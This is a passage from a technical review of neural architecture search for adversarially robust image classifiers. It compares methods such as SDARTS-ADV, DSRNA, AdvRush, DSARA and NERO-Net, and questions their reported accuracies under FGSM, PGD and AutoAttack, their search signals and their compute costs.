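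The FGSM step size of 2/255 may be a mistake, although it appears in both versions of the paper. SDARTS-ADV's accuracy was only seven points higher under FGSM than under PGD-20. That gap would be very small if FGSM took a single step of 2/255, because PGD-20 takes 20 steps and can go four times as far. RobNet-free had a similar gap of under six points with both attacks at 8/255. The results make more sense if FGSM was set to 8/255 for all the networks.

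The ImageNet comparison has a similar problem. Its figures for RobNet-large, 61.26% clean accuracy and 37.14% under PGD-100, agree with Guo and colleagues' results at ε = 4/255, but Hosseini and colleagues give their attack size as 2/255. SDARTS-ADV's 46.5% is about nine points higher, but the attack on it may have been only half as large.

The comparison on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, also has a weak baseline. RobNet-large classified only 90.7% of clean digits correctly, while a small undefended network from Mądry and colleagues had reached 99.2%. Adversarial training may account for some of the difference, but a gap this large on such an easy dataset suggests that RobNet-large was poorly trained.

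The ranking also depends on the kind of attack. SDARTS-ADV was less robust than RobNet-free under C&W and under an l2-bounded version of AutoAttack, where SDARTS-ADV reached 41.0% and RobNet-free reached 46.3%.

Hosseini and colleagues also calculated certified distances, within which no perturbation can change the prediction. Because these distances are mathematically proven, a weak attack can't inflate them. On CIFAR-10, the average l-infinity distance was 0.0024 for RobNet-large, 0.0039 for SDARTS-ADV and 0.0049 for DSRNA-CB. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, 0.0039 is about one of the 255 intensity levels, an eighth of the usual attack size. The networks were trained differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture either.

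### A comparison with the same training

Qian, Huang and colleagues, in *Robust Network Architecture Search via Feature Distortion Restraining*, trained DSRNA's architecture and many others on CIFAR-10 with the same PGD-7 procedure. They developed RNAS, a competing method, and left out SDARTS-ADV, but their results still allow a comparison of architectures under identical training.

| Architecture | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
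|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.6% | 48.8% | 43.4% |
| DARTS | 83.8% | 44.9% | 40.0% |
| PC-DARTS | 83.9% | 41.9% | 37.5% |
| RobNet-free | 84.0% | 51.7% | 48.1% |
| DSRNA | 81.0% | 51.3% | 48.9% |

DSRNA's lead of more than seven points over RobNet-free under PGD-20 disappears. Its clean accuracy here is 81.0%, compared with 97.0% when Qian and colleagues trained the same architecture normally. They did not try Jacobian regularisation, so they have not shown that the original figures are wrong. But if DSRNA's reported advantage is real, much of it must come from the training procedure.

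They also tested normally trained networks against FGSM at 8/255. DARTS still classified 50.6% of the images correctly, and PC-DARTS 52.8%. A network with no defence can therefore look fairly robust against a single-step attack, so the FGSM column in DSRNA's table is particularly weak evidence.

The 56.9% for SDARTS-ADV can't be credited to adversarial training on architecture parameters. A direct test would build networks of the same size from DARTS, SDARTS-RS and SDARTS-ADV cells, train them all with PGD-7 and measure their robustness with AutoAttack. SDARTS-ADV might well do better than DARTS, because DARTS chose very poor cells in the benchmark from Wu and colleagues, and a more stable search could gain many points just by avoiding them. Including SDARTS-RS would show whether the adversarial shifts add anything to that, since random shifts also prevent the collapse.

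## Updating architecture parameters on adversarial images

A search can attack the images, measure the loss on them and adjust α to reduce it, whereas SDARTS-ADV attacks the architecture parameters. Attacking the images is the most direct way to bring adversarial training into a differentiable search, because the search then minimises the kind of loss that matters after retraining. Results range from well below ordinary DARTS to well above it.

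### One iteration of the search

The problem is the two-level DARTS problem with an attack at each level:

minimise over α: E_val [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(ŵ(α), α; x + δ) ]

where ŵ(α) is the w that minimises E_train [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(w, α; x + δ) ]

E_val and E_train are averages over the validation and training images. As in DARTS, the search alternates between the two levels, and one iteration has four steps:

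1. Run PGD-7 on a batch of training images against the current supernet.
2. Take a gradient step on w using the perturbed training images.
3. Run PGD-7 on a batch of validation images against the supernet with its new weights.
4. Hold these perturbed images fixed, compute the gradient of their loss with respect to α, and take a step on α.

Discretisation and retraining then follow as usual.

An attack can change which operations the update favours. On the example edge from the background section, the convolution's output was 3.0 and the identity's was 2.0, and gradient descent raised only the convolution's α. Suppose an attack lowers the identity's output to 1.9 and the convolution's to 1.2. The convolution's output falls further because its filter adds up small changes at several positions. The mixture is now about 1.29. With the same slope and step size, the convolution's α falls from 1.0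 to 0.98 and the identity's rises from 0.5 to 0.60.

The update rewards operations that pass on less of the perturbation, as intended. But early in the search, it may also penalise convolutions just because their filters have not yet learned to resist the attack.

### The PGD Search result

AdvRush, the DARTS-based search in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, favours architectures whose loss varies smoothly around each clean image. Its developers compared it with "PGD Search", which applies PGD adversarial training to both w and α. They retrained all the chosen architectures on CIFAR-10 with the same PGD-7 procedure at ε = 8/255.

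| Search | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD Search | 50 | 82.3% | 46.9% |
| DARTS | 60 | 84.0% | 52.0% |
| AdvRush | 60 | 87.3% | 53.1% |

PGD Search did five points worse than DARTS, which used no adversarial images during its search. The retraining settings probably don't explain a gap this large, because when the developers changed one of them, the weight decay, the scores of seven other architectures moved by less than three points each.

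They also ran six other adversarial searches, three with FGSM and three with PGD. Some used adversarial images from the start, while others trained normally for 50 epochs first. The table shows the resulting architectures, each with 16 operations across its two cells.

| Attack in search | Normal + adversarial epochs | Parameters (millions) | Pooling or identity | Separable convolutions | Dilated convolutions | PGD-20 |
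|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0 + 50 | 2.9 | 7 | 2 | 7 | 48.8% |
| FGSM | 0 + 60 | 3.0 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 48.4% |
| FGSM | 50 + 10 | 2.3 | 12 | 1 | 3 | 46.5% |
| PGD | 0 + 50 | 2.3 | 5 | 0 | 11 | 46.4% |
| PGD | 0 + 60 | 2.1 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 46.2% |
| PGD | 50 + 10 | 2.3 | 12 | 1 | 3 | 46.8% |
| None (AdvRush) | 60 + 0 | 4.2 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 53.1% |

All six scored below DARTS. The stronger attack did not help either, since none of the PGD searches beat the two that used FGSM from the start.

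### Why the adversarial searches failed

AdvRush suggests, without testing it, that the two levels of the search interfere with each other as they alternate between clean and perturbed images. This explanation fits PGD Search poorly, because both levels of that search train on perturbed images.

They tested training the supernet normally for fifty epochs before starting the attacks. This raised the score by about half a point with PGD and lowered it by about two points with FGSM, so an untrained supernet is not the main problem.

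The chosen operations are a better clue. DARTS is known to drift towards operations without weights, but here it did so only in the two searches that started with normal training, where pooling and identity filled 12 of the 16 places. The searches that were adversarial from the start mostly chose dilated convolutions, whose filters sample positions spaced further apart. All six architectures have almost no separable convolutions, which have the most weights of any candidate operation. The developers did not put separable convolutions back into these architectures to test the effect.

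Having few weights could by itself lower the scores, but it can't account for the whole gap. *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures* (Ou, Xie and colleagues, 2022) lists DSRNA's architecture at 49.1% under PGD-20 with only 2.0 million parameters, after very similar adversarial training. Widening the six networks to AdvRush's 4.2 million parameters and retraining them would be a cleaner test.

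The six architectures also classified clean images fairly poorly, with 93.1% to 95.1% accuracy after normal training, compared with 97.5% for DARTS. The search seems to have failed in general, but low clean accuracy isn't enough to explain the lack of robustness. With other settings, AdvRush found architectures that reached only about 95% after normal training and still scored around 53% under PGD-20 after adversarial training.

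Two other plausible explanations remain untested. The supernet may be too small to fit adversarial images well, as Mądry and colleagues found with their smallest networks. If so, its loss would poorly predict how a large retrained network will behave. Repeating PGD Search with wider supernets would test this. Alternatively, the supernet's robustness may depend on the mixture of operations and disappear at discretisation. Measuring its robust accuracy just before and after that step, much as Zela and colleagues did for clean accuracy, would test this second explanation.

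### DSARA: separate cells and two losses

Ou and colleagues had much better results with adversarial updates of α. Their method, DSARA, changes both the search space and how the search updates α.

A DARTS network has three parts separated by two reduction cells, which shrink the feature maps. All three parts repeat the same normal cell, and the number of channels doubles at each reduction, giving a ratio of 1:2:4. DSARA uses a separate cell for the third part and keeps the number of channels constant at the second reduction, so the ratio becomes 1:2:2. Ou and colleagues call the cells in the first two parts "accurate" and those in the third "robust", but the candidate operations are the same for both.

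The search follows the four steps above for 20 epochs. For the next 10, it still trains w on adversarial images but updates α using both the natural loss (the loss on clean images) and the adversarial loss. The search uses PGD-7 attacks with ε = 2/255, a quarter of the value used in retraining.

The second stage has to combine two gradients that may disagree. Let g be the gradient of the natural validation loss with respect to α, and h the gradient of the adversarial one. DSARA uses the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA):

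γ = (h − g) · h / ‖g − h‖², limited to the range from 0 to 1

α ← α − η ( γ g + (1 − γ) h )

This γ makes the combined gradient as short as possible. When γ is strictly between 0 and 1, a small step lowers both losses at the same rate. At 0 or 1, the step follows whichever gradient is shorter. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the combined gradient is zero and α does not change, because no small step could lower both losses.

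For example, suppose there are two architecture parameters, with g = (1, 0) and h = (−2, 2). Adding the gradients gives (−1, 2), and a step against this sum lowers the adversarial loss but raises the natural one. MGDA gives γ = 10/13 and a combined gradient of about (0.31, 0.46). A small step against it lowers both losses by 0.31 times the step size.

The guarantee is weaker in practice because the gradients come from small batches and the search uses the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's step separately. If Adam made the two steps in the example equal, the natural loss would still fall but the adversarial loss would stay about the same.

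After PGD-7 retraining on CIFAR-10, the DSARA network reached 85.9% clean accuracy, 55.9% under PGD-20 and 52.7% under AutoAttack, compared with 85.6%, 52.8% and 49.3% for AdvRush. In the same comparison, the ten-cell Anti-Bandit NAS network from Chen and colleagues scored 50.5% under PGD-20 but only 16.0% under AutoAttack, so most of its apparent robustness was not real.

### Does the search space or the update earn the gain?

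Ou and colleagues repeated the search with parts of the method removed. The table shows accuracy under PGD-20 after retraining. All four searches updated α on adversarial images.

| Search space | Adversarial loss only | Both losses, combined by MGDA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DARTS space | 54.0% | 51.8% |
| DSARA space | 54.0% | 55.9% |

When the search used only the adversarial loss, the new space made no difference to robust accuracy, though it raised clean accuracy from 83.5% to 85.2%. Adding the natural loss in the ordinary space lowered robust accuracy by about two points. Robust accuracy improved only when the search combined the two changes. In the DSARA space, replacing MGDA with a plain sum of the two losses gave 53.7%, so MGDA appears to add about two points. But these figures don't come from repeated runs, and the search could easily produce two-point differences by settling on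 a different cell.

The top-left figure is the most surprising. It comes from DARTS with adversarial updates in the ordinary space, which is essentially PGD Search, yet it is seven points higher than PGD Search's result. Ou and colleagues used a weak attack during the search and a supernet with more channels than usual. Their adversarial-only stage was also much shorter than PGD Search's 50 epochs, which may have stopped the search before it deteriorated. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and running PGD Search with each change separately would show which one does.

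The search space affects how much computation the final network performs. Ou and colleagues also varied which parts of the network share a cell and how the channels grow, running a new search for each variation.

| Parts that share a cell | Channel ratio | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second (DSARA) | 1:2:2 | 85.9% | 55.9% |
| Second and third | 1:2:2 | 81.7% | 52.5% |
| First and third | 1:2:2 | 80.4% | 50.7% |
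| First and second | 1:2:3 | 83.0% | 53.0% |
| First and second | 1:2:4 | 83.0% | 52.4% |
| All three (ordinary) | 1:2:4 | 83.2% | 51.8% |

With the ordinary channel ratio, giving the third part its own cell added only half a point. Changing the ratio to 1:2:2 then added 3.5 points. The ratio can't be the whole explanation, since two other arrangements with the same ratio did much worse. The table lacks the most useful control, one shared cell with the 1:2:2 ratio.

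The new ratio matters because it puts more channels where the feature maps are large. The number of weights in a cell grows roughly with the square of its channels, and the computation is roughly the number of weights times the number of positions in the feature map. Each reduction cell divides the number of positions by four. DARTS normally uses 36, 72 and 144 channels, so each of the network's three parts takes about the same computation. DSARA's final network uses 64, 128 and 128. Its first two parts each take (64/36)² ≈ 3.2 times the usual computation and its third about 0.8 times, an average of 2.4, while the network has only about 1.35 times the usual number of weights.

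These estimates agree closely with the reported totals. The DSARA network needs 1,270 million operations per image and has 4.5 million parameters, compared with 547 million operations and 3.3 million parameters for DARTS. Ou and colleagues infer that the extra computation contributes to robustness, and count this in favour of their search space. But any cell could use the same channel layout. To find out what the search contributed, they would also have to train the DARTS and AdvRush cells in a 64-128-128 network.

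The way Ou and colleagues selected architectures may also have raised their scores. They report their best result, and say that if "testing performance" fell sharply during the second stage, they would use an architecture from before the fall. If "testing performance" means accuracy on the test images, the final figures are somewhat too high.

### ARNAS repeats the result

*Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search* (Ou, Feng and Sun, 2024) presents ARNAS, a later version of the method. It uses the same search space and MGDA, but applies both losses for all 50 epochs instead of adding the natural loss at the end. The search attack is four times as large, at 8/255.

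ARNAS does not provide independent support for DSARA. Its CIFAR-10 results under every attack, its parameter count and all six rows of its search-space comparison are identical to DSARA's. Both papers also report a gain of 2.78 points over the ordinary space under PGD-20, but their own tables show 4.05 points. Two searches with such different settings would be very unlikely to produce the same figures to two decimal places, so it is unclear which of them found the network.

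The papers also disagree about whether to use both losses from the start. In the DSARA paper, Ou and colleagues say that when they tried this, the validation loss fell smoothly but the retrained network performed poorly. ARNAS takes this approach and reports success. The settings differ enough that both reports could be true, but neither paper explains why the results differed.

A new setting in ARNAS multiplies the adversarial loss by 0.1. This increases the loss's influence on the update, because MGDA gives more weight to the shorter gradient. In an ordinary sum, the same factor would reduce the loss's influence. If the adversarial gradient h and the other loss's gradient g are perpendicular and equally long, MGDA weights them equally. After h shrinks to a tenth of its length, the combined gradient's component along h is ten times as large as its component along g.

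The CIFAR-10 figures for DSARA and ARNAS match, but the Tiny-ImageNet results differ. Accuracy under FGSM rose from 19.0% for DSARA to 50.0% for ARNAS, while accuracy under PGD-20 rose only from 17.6% to 21.5%. The gap of almost 30 points between the two attacks on ARNAS suggests that the network's gradients give FGSM poor attack directions, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. The FGSM figure is therefore poor evidence of robustness, although Ou and colleagues treat it as a major success.

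They also ran ARNAS with four random seeds and examined the ten best architectures from each run. The early cells mostly used separable convolutions, while the late cells tended to use dilated convolutions and never used the identity. This may help explain why PGD Search did so badly. It uses one normal cell for the whole network, so a tendency toward dilated convolutions near the output would affect the early layers too. No one has tested this directly, but a simple experiment would be to swap the early and late cells in a finished ARNAS network and retrain it.

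### Several attack strengths at once

Most robust searches use a single attack size. Cheng, Li and colleagues, in *Neural Architecture Search for Wide Spectrum Adversarial Robustness*, developed Wsr-NAS to find architectures that resist attacks of many sizes. It minimises a weighted sum of losses:

0.8 · L_natural + 0.2 · Σᵢ βᵢ L_εᵢ

Each L_εᵢ is the validation loss under an attack of size εᵢ, and the weights βᵢ add up to one.

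Running PGD at every perturbation size would take a lot of time, so Wsr-NAS runs it at three sizes and trains a small network to produce perturbations for three or eight more. A second small network learns to predict all the validation losses from the architecture parameters α. The search updates α with the gradient of these predictions, so it doesn't compute a gradient through the supernet for that step. The quality of the update depends on how well the second network has learned from the architectures sampled so far.

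Cheng and colleagues retrained the chosen architectures with PGD-7 and tested them against attacks of four sizes, on a scale where intensities run from 0 to 1. The smallest, 0.03, is close to the usual 8/255. PVLL is the search method that Wsr-NAS extends, and here it uses no adversarial losses. RACL is the method from *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*.

| Network | Clean | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.17 | ε = 0.25 |
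|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVLL | 81.3% | 47.4% | 15.7% | 7.3% | 3.8% |
| RACL | 80.7% | 47.9% | 22.4% | 14.0% | 9.4% |
| AdvRush | 82.0% | 48.7% | 22.3% | 10.8% | 4.9% |
| WsrNet-Basic | 80.8% | 48.9% | 22.3% | 15.7% | 12.4% |
| WsrNet-Robust | 78.3% | 48.4% | 27.2% | 20.3% | 15.5% |

WsrNet-Basic averages 24.8% accuracy over the four attack sizes, compared with 21.7% for AdvRush. Nearly all of that lead comes from the two largest attacks, where the figures mean little. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a classifier that gives every image the same label would score 10% at any attack size, and WsrNet-Basic scores only 2.4 points above that at ε = 0.25.

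WsrNet-Robust has the same architecture as WsrNet-Basic, but Cheng and colleagues tuned its training to give up some clean accuracy for robustness. This raised its average by 3.1 points, more than twice WsrNet-Basic's 1.4-point lead over RACL. They also tuned the training of RACL and AdvRush but do not list PVLL among the networks they tuned, so PVLL's 1.5-point deficit at ε = 0.03 may not be due to its architecture.

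Cheng and colleagues tested this more directly by varying the number of attack sizes in the search and running PGD at each one. After TRADES retraining, average robust accuracy was 21.7% with one size, 22.1% with three and 22.9% with six. The increase is in the expected direction, but it is small and based on one architecture per setting. They acknowledge that at ε = 0.03 their networks can be one or two points less robust than the best existing ones.

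### Small networks and generated validation images

DSARA shows how easily a search can gain robustness by building a network that needs more computation. *LRNAS* (Feng, Lv and colleagues, 2025) instead searches for small networks that are both accurate and robust. It estimates how much each component of the search space contributes, then greedily selects beneficial components while keeping the model small. Greedy selection is fast, but it can miss components that work well only in combination, as the separate cells and the two losses seem to do in DSARA.

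*Improving Neural Architecture Search by Minimizing Worst-Case Validation Loss* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) replaces the attack on validation images with a generative model that produces difficult validation examples. The search then adjusts the architecture to lower the loss on these examples. The outer problem resembles PGD Search, but a generated example need not lie within a fixed distance of any real image. The abstract reports experiments on a variety of datasets but mentions no tests against norm-bounded attacks. Good performance on generated examples would not by itself show that an architecture resists PGD or AutoAttack.

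## Search signals that replace adversarial training

Some researchers think that a search doesn't need adversarial images. Hosseini and colleagues argue that adversarial training promotes robust architectures only indirectly, and that a search should maximise an explicit measure of robustness instead. In *AdvRush*, Mok, Na and colleagues (2021) took the failure of PGD Search and their other adversarial searches as support for a similar approach.

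Methods of this kind usually add a penalty P to the DARTS objective:

minimise over α: L_val(ŵ(α), α) + γ · P(ŵ(α), α)

As in DARTS, ŵ(α) minimises the training loss. Both losses use clean images, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Any adversarial training happens only when the chosen architecture is retrained.

### RACL: limiting how much a network amplifies changes

RACL, the method in *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures*, uses the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio of a change in a function's output to the change in its input. If the loss has Lipschitz constant λ, a perturbation of length ε can raise the loss by at most λε.

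RACL builds on PC-DARTS, which has a second set of architecture parameters, β, to weight the edges entering each node. It bounds the constant by a product over all cells and nodes:

λ ≤ C · Π_cells Π_nodes Σ_edges β · ( Σₒ αₒ λₒ )

C covers the loss function and the final classifier, and λₒ is the constant of a single operation. λₒ is 0 for the zero operation, 1 for the identity and max pooling, and 1/√S for average pooling with stride S. For a convolution, it is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. The search holds the weights fixed while it updates the architecture parameters, so the bound then depends only on α and β.

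Suppose an edge mixes the identity with a convolution whose constant is 3. With equal shares, the edge's constant is at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If the identity's share rises to 0.8, the limit falls to 1.4. The supernet has eight cells with four intermediate nodes each, so the product has 32 factors. The bound would be about 4.3 billion if every factor were 2 and about 47,000 if every factor were 1.4.

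Even the smaller figure is too loose to be a useful guarantee. Changing all 3,072 intensities by 8/255 gives a perturbation of l2 length 1.74, so with C = 1 the bound allows the loss to rise by about 80,000. A classifier that gives all ten CIFAR-10 classes equal probability has a loss of only 2.3. A loose bound could still rank architectures correctly, but there are reasons to doubt that this one does.

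The product is not a valid bound when some factors are below 1. Suppose two nodes both read the cell's input, and one doubles any change while the other shrinks it to a tenth. The cell outputs both feature maps side by side, so it at least doubles the change, but the product is 0.2. The search can therefore lower its bound by almost shutting off one node, even if the others stay equally sensitive. Batch normalisation follows the convolutions in these blocks and cancels any overall scaling of their filters, so halving the filters would also lower λₒ without making the block less sensitive.

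RACL also learns a distribution for each architecture parameter instead of a single value. The distributions are log-normal, which means that the logarithm of the parameter follows a bell curve. This keeps the parameters positive and gives the whole bound an approximately log-normal distribution. If its logarithm has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the bound stays below a target λ* with 90% probability when

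ln λ* − μ ≥ 1.28 σ

To make this constraint convex, RACL replaces σ with σ², which weakens the constraint when σ is below 1. At σ = 0.5, for example, the new constraint ensures a probability of only 74%.

After PGD-7 retraining, RACL's architecture reached 53.3% accuracy under PGD-10, compared with 48.1% for one found without the distributions. Making the constraint's penalty ten times weaker gave 45.5%, and making it ten times stronger gave 51.2%. The constraint clearly affects which architecture the search finds, but accuracy depends almost as much on the attack, and the best result fell to 49.3% under PGD-20.

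### DSRNA: certified bounds and Jacobians

DSRNA has two versions, which use different robustness measures R. Both set P = −R and γ = 0.01.

DSRNA-CB uses certified bounds. It calculates limits on each operation's output when the input can vary within a given range, then scales those limits by the architecture parameters. Suppose an input lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and a convolution triples it. If the convolution has a share of 0.6 and the identity 0.4, the edge's output lies between 1.98 and 2.42. With shares of 0.2 and 0.8, the range narrows to between 1.26 and 1.54. Carrying these limits through the network gives limits on its output scores. If the correct class's lowest possible score is above every other class's highest, no perturbation in the range can change the prediction.

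DSRNA-Jacobian needs less computation. It estimates how far the K output scores can move under an l-infinity perturbation of size δ:

average change ≲ (δ / K) · Σₖ Σⱼ |∂fₖ / ∂xⱼ|

The derivatives depend on α because the architecture parameters scale every operation's output. Like Jacobian regularisation, the measure captures the slope only at the clean image. It also doesn't account for how far apart the classes' scores are, so multiplying every score by 0.1 cuts the measure to a tenth without changing any of the network's decisions.

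Hosseini and colleagues write that their methods are "guaranteed to obtain robust architectures" because they maximise these measures directly. But the measures are computed with the supernet's current weights, which retraining discards, and a certificate is valid only for the weights used to compute it. For example, if the correct class leads by 1.5 and its lead can shrink by at most 5 per unit of perturbation, the safe distance is 0.3. If retraining the same architecture produces weights that give the same lead but let it shrink by up to 30 per unit, the safe distance falls to 0.05.

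The certificates that Hosseini and colleagues computed for the finished networks don't support such a strong claim either. DSRNA-CB's average certified distance of 0.0049 on CIFAR-10 is less than a sixth of the usual attack size. DSRNA-Jacobian reached 0.0048 without using certificates in its search, so optimising them directly made little difference. Under PGD-100 on ImageNet, SDARTS-ADV did slightly better than both versions of DSRNA.

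The distinction between explicit and implicit objectives is also less clear than it sounds, because the loss on attacked images is an explicit measure of robustness too. PGD may miss the worst perturbation and so underestimate how vulnerable the network is, while a certified bound tends to overestimate it.

### AdvRush: penalising changes in the gradient

AdvRush favours architectures whose loss has little curvature around each image. SDARTS reduces curvature too, but with respect to the architecture parameters, whereas AdvRush deals with curvature with respect to the image's intensities. The full table of second derivatives would have over nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image, so Mok and colleagues compare the gradient at two points instead:

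P = ‖ ∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x) ‖

Here z is the FGSM direction scaled to length 1, and h is 1.5. The gradients come from the supernet and therefore depend on α, so the search can shift α towards operations that keep them steady.

The penalty measures how much the loss's slope changes, not how steep it is. If the loss rises steeply in a straight line, the gradient is the same at both points and the penalty is zero, even though FGSM would succeed easily. RACL and DSRNA-Jacobian are designed to limit the slope itself.

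AdvRush runs ordinary DARTS for 50 epochs and adds the penalty for the last ten, because the loss surface of an untrained supernet contains little useful information. The weights train on clean images throughout.

The theoretical argument for the penalty is that the worst-case loss grows with the largest curvature if the gradient points in the direction of that curvature. Feng, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation*, cite CIFAR-10 measurements of this alignment, which was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after (1 is perfect alignment). AdvRush applies the argument to a supernet trained on clean images, where the alignment is probably poor.

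Mok and colleagues tested five penalty strengths and retrained each resulting architecture with PGD-7.

| γ | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 85.7% | 52.7% | 49.1% |
| 0.005 | 85.7% | 52.9% | 49.6% |
| 0.01 (default) | 87.3% | 53.1% | 50.0% |
| 0.02 | 83.2% | 53.4% | 49.6% |
| 0.1 | 83.0% | 53.7% | 49.1% |

Accuracy under PGD-20 rises with the penalty, but only by one point over a hundredfold range. Under AutoAttack, the strongest and weakest penalties give the same result. Mok and colleagues conclude that the method isn't very sensitive to γ as long as γ is small, since larger values lower clean accuracy by about four points. All five architectures did better under PGD-20 than the DARTS architecture in their main comparison, which reached 50.5%. But each setting produced only one architecture, so it is unclear how much of that lead comes from the penalty.

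### Scoring networks before training

A zero-cost proxy is a number used to predict how well a network will perform after training. It is calculated from the network's random initial weights, usually with one forward and one backward pass. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper, 2023) tested 15 of them on every architecture in the search space that Wu and colleagues later used for their benchmark. All the networks had been trained normally. The table shows how much of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy the proxies explained, as R² on architectures held out from fitting. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. The attacks used ε = 1/255.

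| Accuracy predicted | All 15 proxies | Most important proxy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| FGSM | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| PGD | 0.65 | −0.31 |

A single proxy predicts clean accuracy fairly well, but predicting robustness takes several. The difference was smaller on a reduced version of ImageNet, where the best single proxy scored 0.61 for clean accuracy and 0.58 for robustness to PGD attacks.

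Feng and colleagues designed a proxy specifically for robustness. It combines AdvRush's change in gradient, computed on the untrained network, with an average from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far a weight update made for one image also changes the output for another. The theory calls for a kernel computed on adversarial images, but Feng and colleagues use clean images to save time. They argue that the smallest eigenvalues of the two kernels are negatively correlated, because

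adversarial eigenvalue = −(clean eigenvalue) + a loss term + ξ

This equation does not establish a correlation, because the slack term ξ can take a different value for each network. For example, if the loss term is 0.5 in two networks, both eigenvalues can rise from 1 in the first to 2 in the second, with ξ rising from 1.5 to 3.5.

On 223 adversarially trained networks from the DARTS space, the proxy's scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.33 with robust accuracy, so they ranked about two in three pairs of networks correctly. This was the best result among the proxies Feng and colleagues compared. They also acknowledge that the proxy wrongly favours architectures without identity connections. These can be hard to train, which a score taken before training can't detect.

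Even so, searching with the proxy produced good architectures. Feng and colleagues scored 1,000 random architectures and retrained the best one with PGD-7, and it reached 52.8% accuracy under PGD-20. Two further runs averaged 52.0%. When they instead chose an architecture using an adversarially trained supernet, much as RobNet does, accuracy was 50.8%. This is only one comparison, but it shows that adversarial training during the search does not necessarily lead to a better architecture than a rough score computed without any training.

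### NERO-Net: evolution without adversarial training

Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço (2026), in *NERO-Net*, argue that adversarial training during a search hides what the architecture itself contributes. Their evolutionary search trains each candidate normally for 10 to 30 minutes, then measures its clean accuracy C and the share A of correctly classified images that it still classifies correctly under FGSM at 8/255. The fitness score combines the two:

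F = 17 · C · A / (C + 16 · A)

This gives clean accuracy more weight. The best candidate had C = 0.875 and A = 0.333, for a score of 0.80. Evolution starts from NSGA-Net, an architecture from an earlier evolutionary search, and changes the layers, their settings and their connections directly, so there are no continuous architecture parameters.

Valentim and colleagues chose FGSM because stronger attacks would reduce the accuracy of nearly every normally trained candidate to almost zero, leaving the search no way to choose between them. They then trained the winner and NSGA-Net ten times each, both normally and with PGD-7. The table counts all test images, including those a network got wrong before the attack.

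| Training | Test | NSGA-Net | NERO-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Clean | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| Normal | FGSM | 38.0% | 44.8% |
| Adversarial | Clean | 84.9% | 84.1% |
| Adversarial | AutoAttack, l-infinity | about 40% | 34.0% |
| Adversarial | Two AutoAttack attacks, l2 limit of 0.5 | about 52% | about 60% |

The search selected for resistance to FGSM after normal training, and the resulting network, NERO-Net, did improve on this. But after adversarial training, NERO-Net was about six points less robust than NSGA-Net, the architecture the search started from, under the same l-infinity limit used in the search. Valentim and colleagues suggest that the training settings suited NSGA-Net better, since it has only 3.4 million parameters and NERO-Net has 26.7 million. They have not yet tested this explanation with adversarial training. NERO-Net has a substantial lead against l2 attacks, though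 the search did not select for it.

### Does the signal predict robustness after adversarial training?

NERO-Net illustrates the main objection to these methods, which is that a measure taken on untrained or normally trained weights may not predict how robust an architecture will be after adversarial training. Wu and colleagues checked this by comparing their benchmark with an earlier one that covers the same architectures after normal training. The table shows how well each accuracy in the earlier benchmark predicts the architectures' ranking by PGD accuracy after adversarial training, with both attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

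| Accuracy after normal training | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 |
| FGSM | 0.94 |
| PGD | 0.38 |

Accuracy under PGD is the most direct measure of robustness but the worst predictor, probably because normally trained networks have almost no accuracy left to compare under attack. Clean accuracy predicts best, so a new robustness measure has to outperform an ordinary search for accurate architectures. But the correlations are high partly because this space contains many poor architectures that are easy to recognise. Even within the adversarially trained benchmark, the clean and robust rankings agree less well near the top.

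Results from Mok and colleagues show a similar pattern. They trained 12 architectures both normally and adversarially: P-DARTS, five from AdvRush and six from their adversarial searches. The ranking by FGSM accuracy after normal training has a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the ranking by PGD-20 accuracy after adversarial training. Without the six from the adversarial searches, which were clearly worse, the correlation is about −0.1. Six architectures are too few for a precise estimate, but FGSM accuracy didn't help choose among the better ones. It can also be a very misleading way to compare different kinds of network. After normal training, RobNet-free had 37.0% accuracy under FGSM and ResNet-18 had 50.7%, but after adversarial training, RobNet-free led by six points under PGD-20.

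Some researchers have worked on both sides of this dispute. Ou and colleagues put an adversarial loss back into the search with ARNAS in 2024, and all three of its developers then worked on the zero-cost proxy that Feng and colleagues published a year later.

The measure used to guide a search may matter less than the weights used to compute it. Wu and colleagues ran a local search using the accuracies of adversarially trained networks. Selecting by PGD accuracy found architectures that averaged 48.1% accuracy under PGD, while selecting by clean accuracy found ones that averaged 47.8%. The best architecture in the whole space reached 48.2%.

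## What the search costs compared with training one network

That local search took almost no computation, but only because Wu and colleagues had already trained every architecture in the space adversarially. Outside a benchmark, researchers have to do the computation for this evidence themselves. The natural comparison is with adversarially training the weights of one fixed network, which is what they would do without a search.

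### Counting passes

A forward-backward pass runs a batch of images through a network and computes the gradients of the loss. Standard training uses one pass per batch and PGD-7 training uses eight, so the usual 200 epochs of PGD-7 training require as many passes as 1,600 epochs of standard training.

A DARTS-based search usually splits the training images into two halves, one for the weights and one for the architecture parameters. An epoch of first-order DARTS makes one pass over each half, so it takes about as much compute as one standard epoch. SDARTS-ADV runs a seven-step attack before every weight update, which raises the compute per epoch to that of 4.5 standard epochs. PGD Search attacks the images in both halves, so each of its epochs takes as much compute as eight standard epochs.

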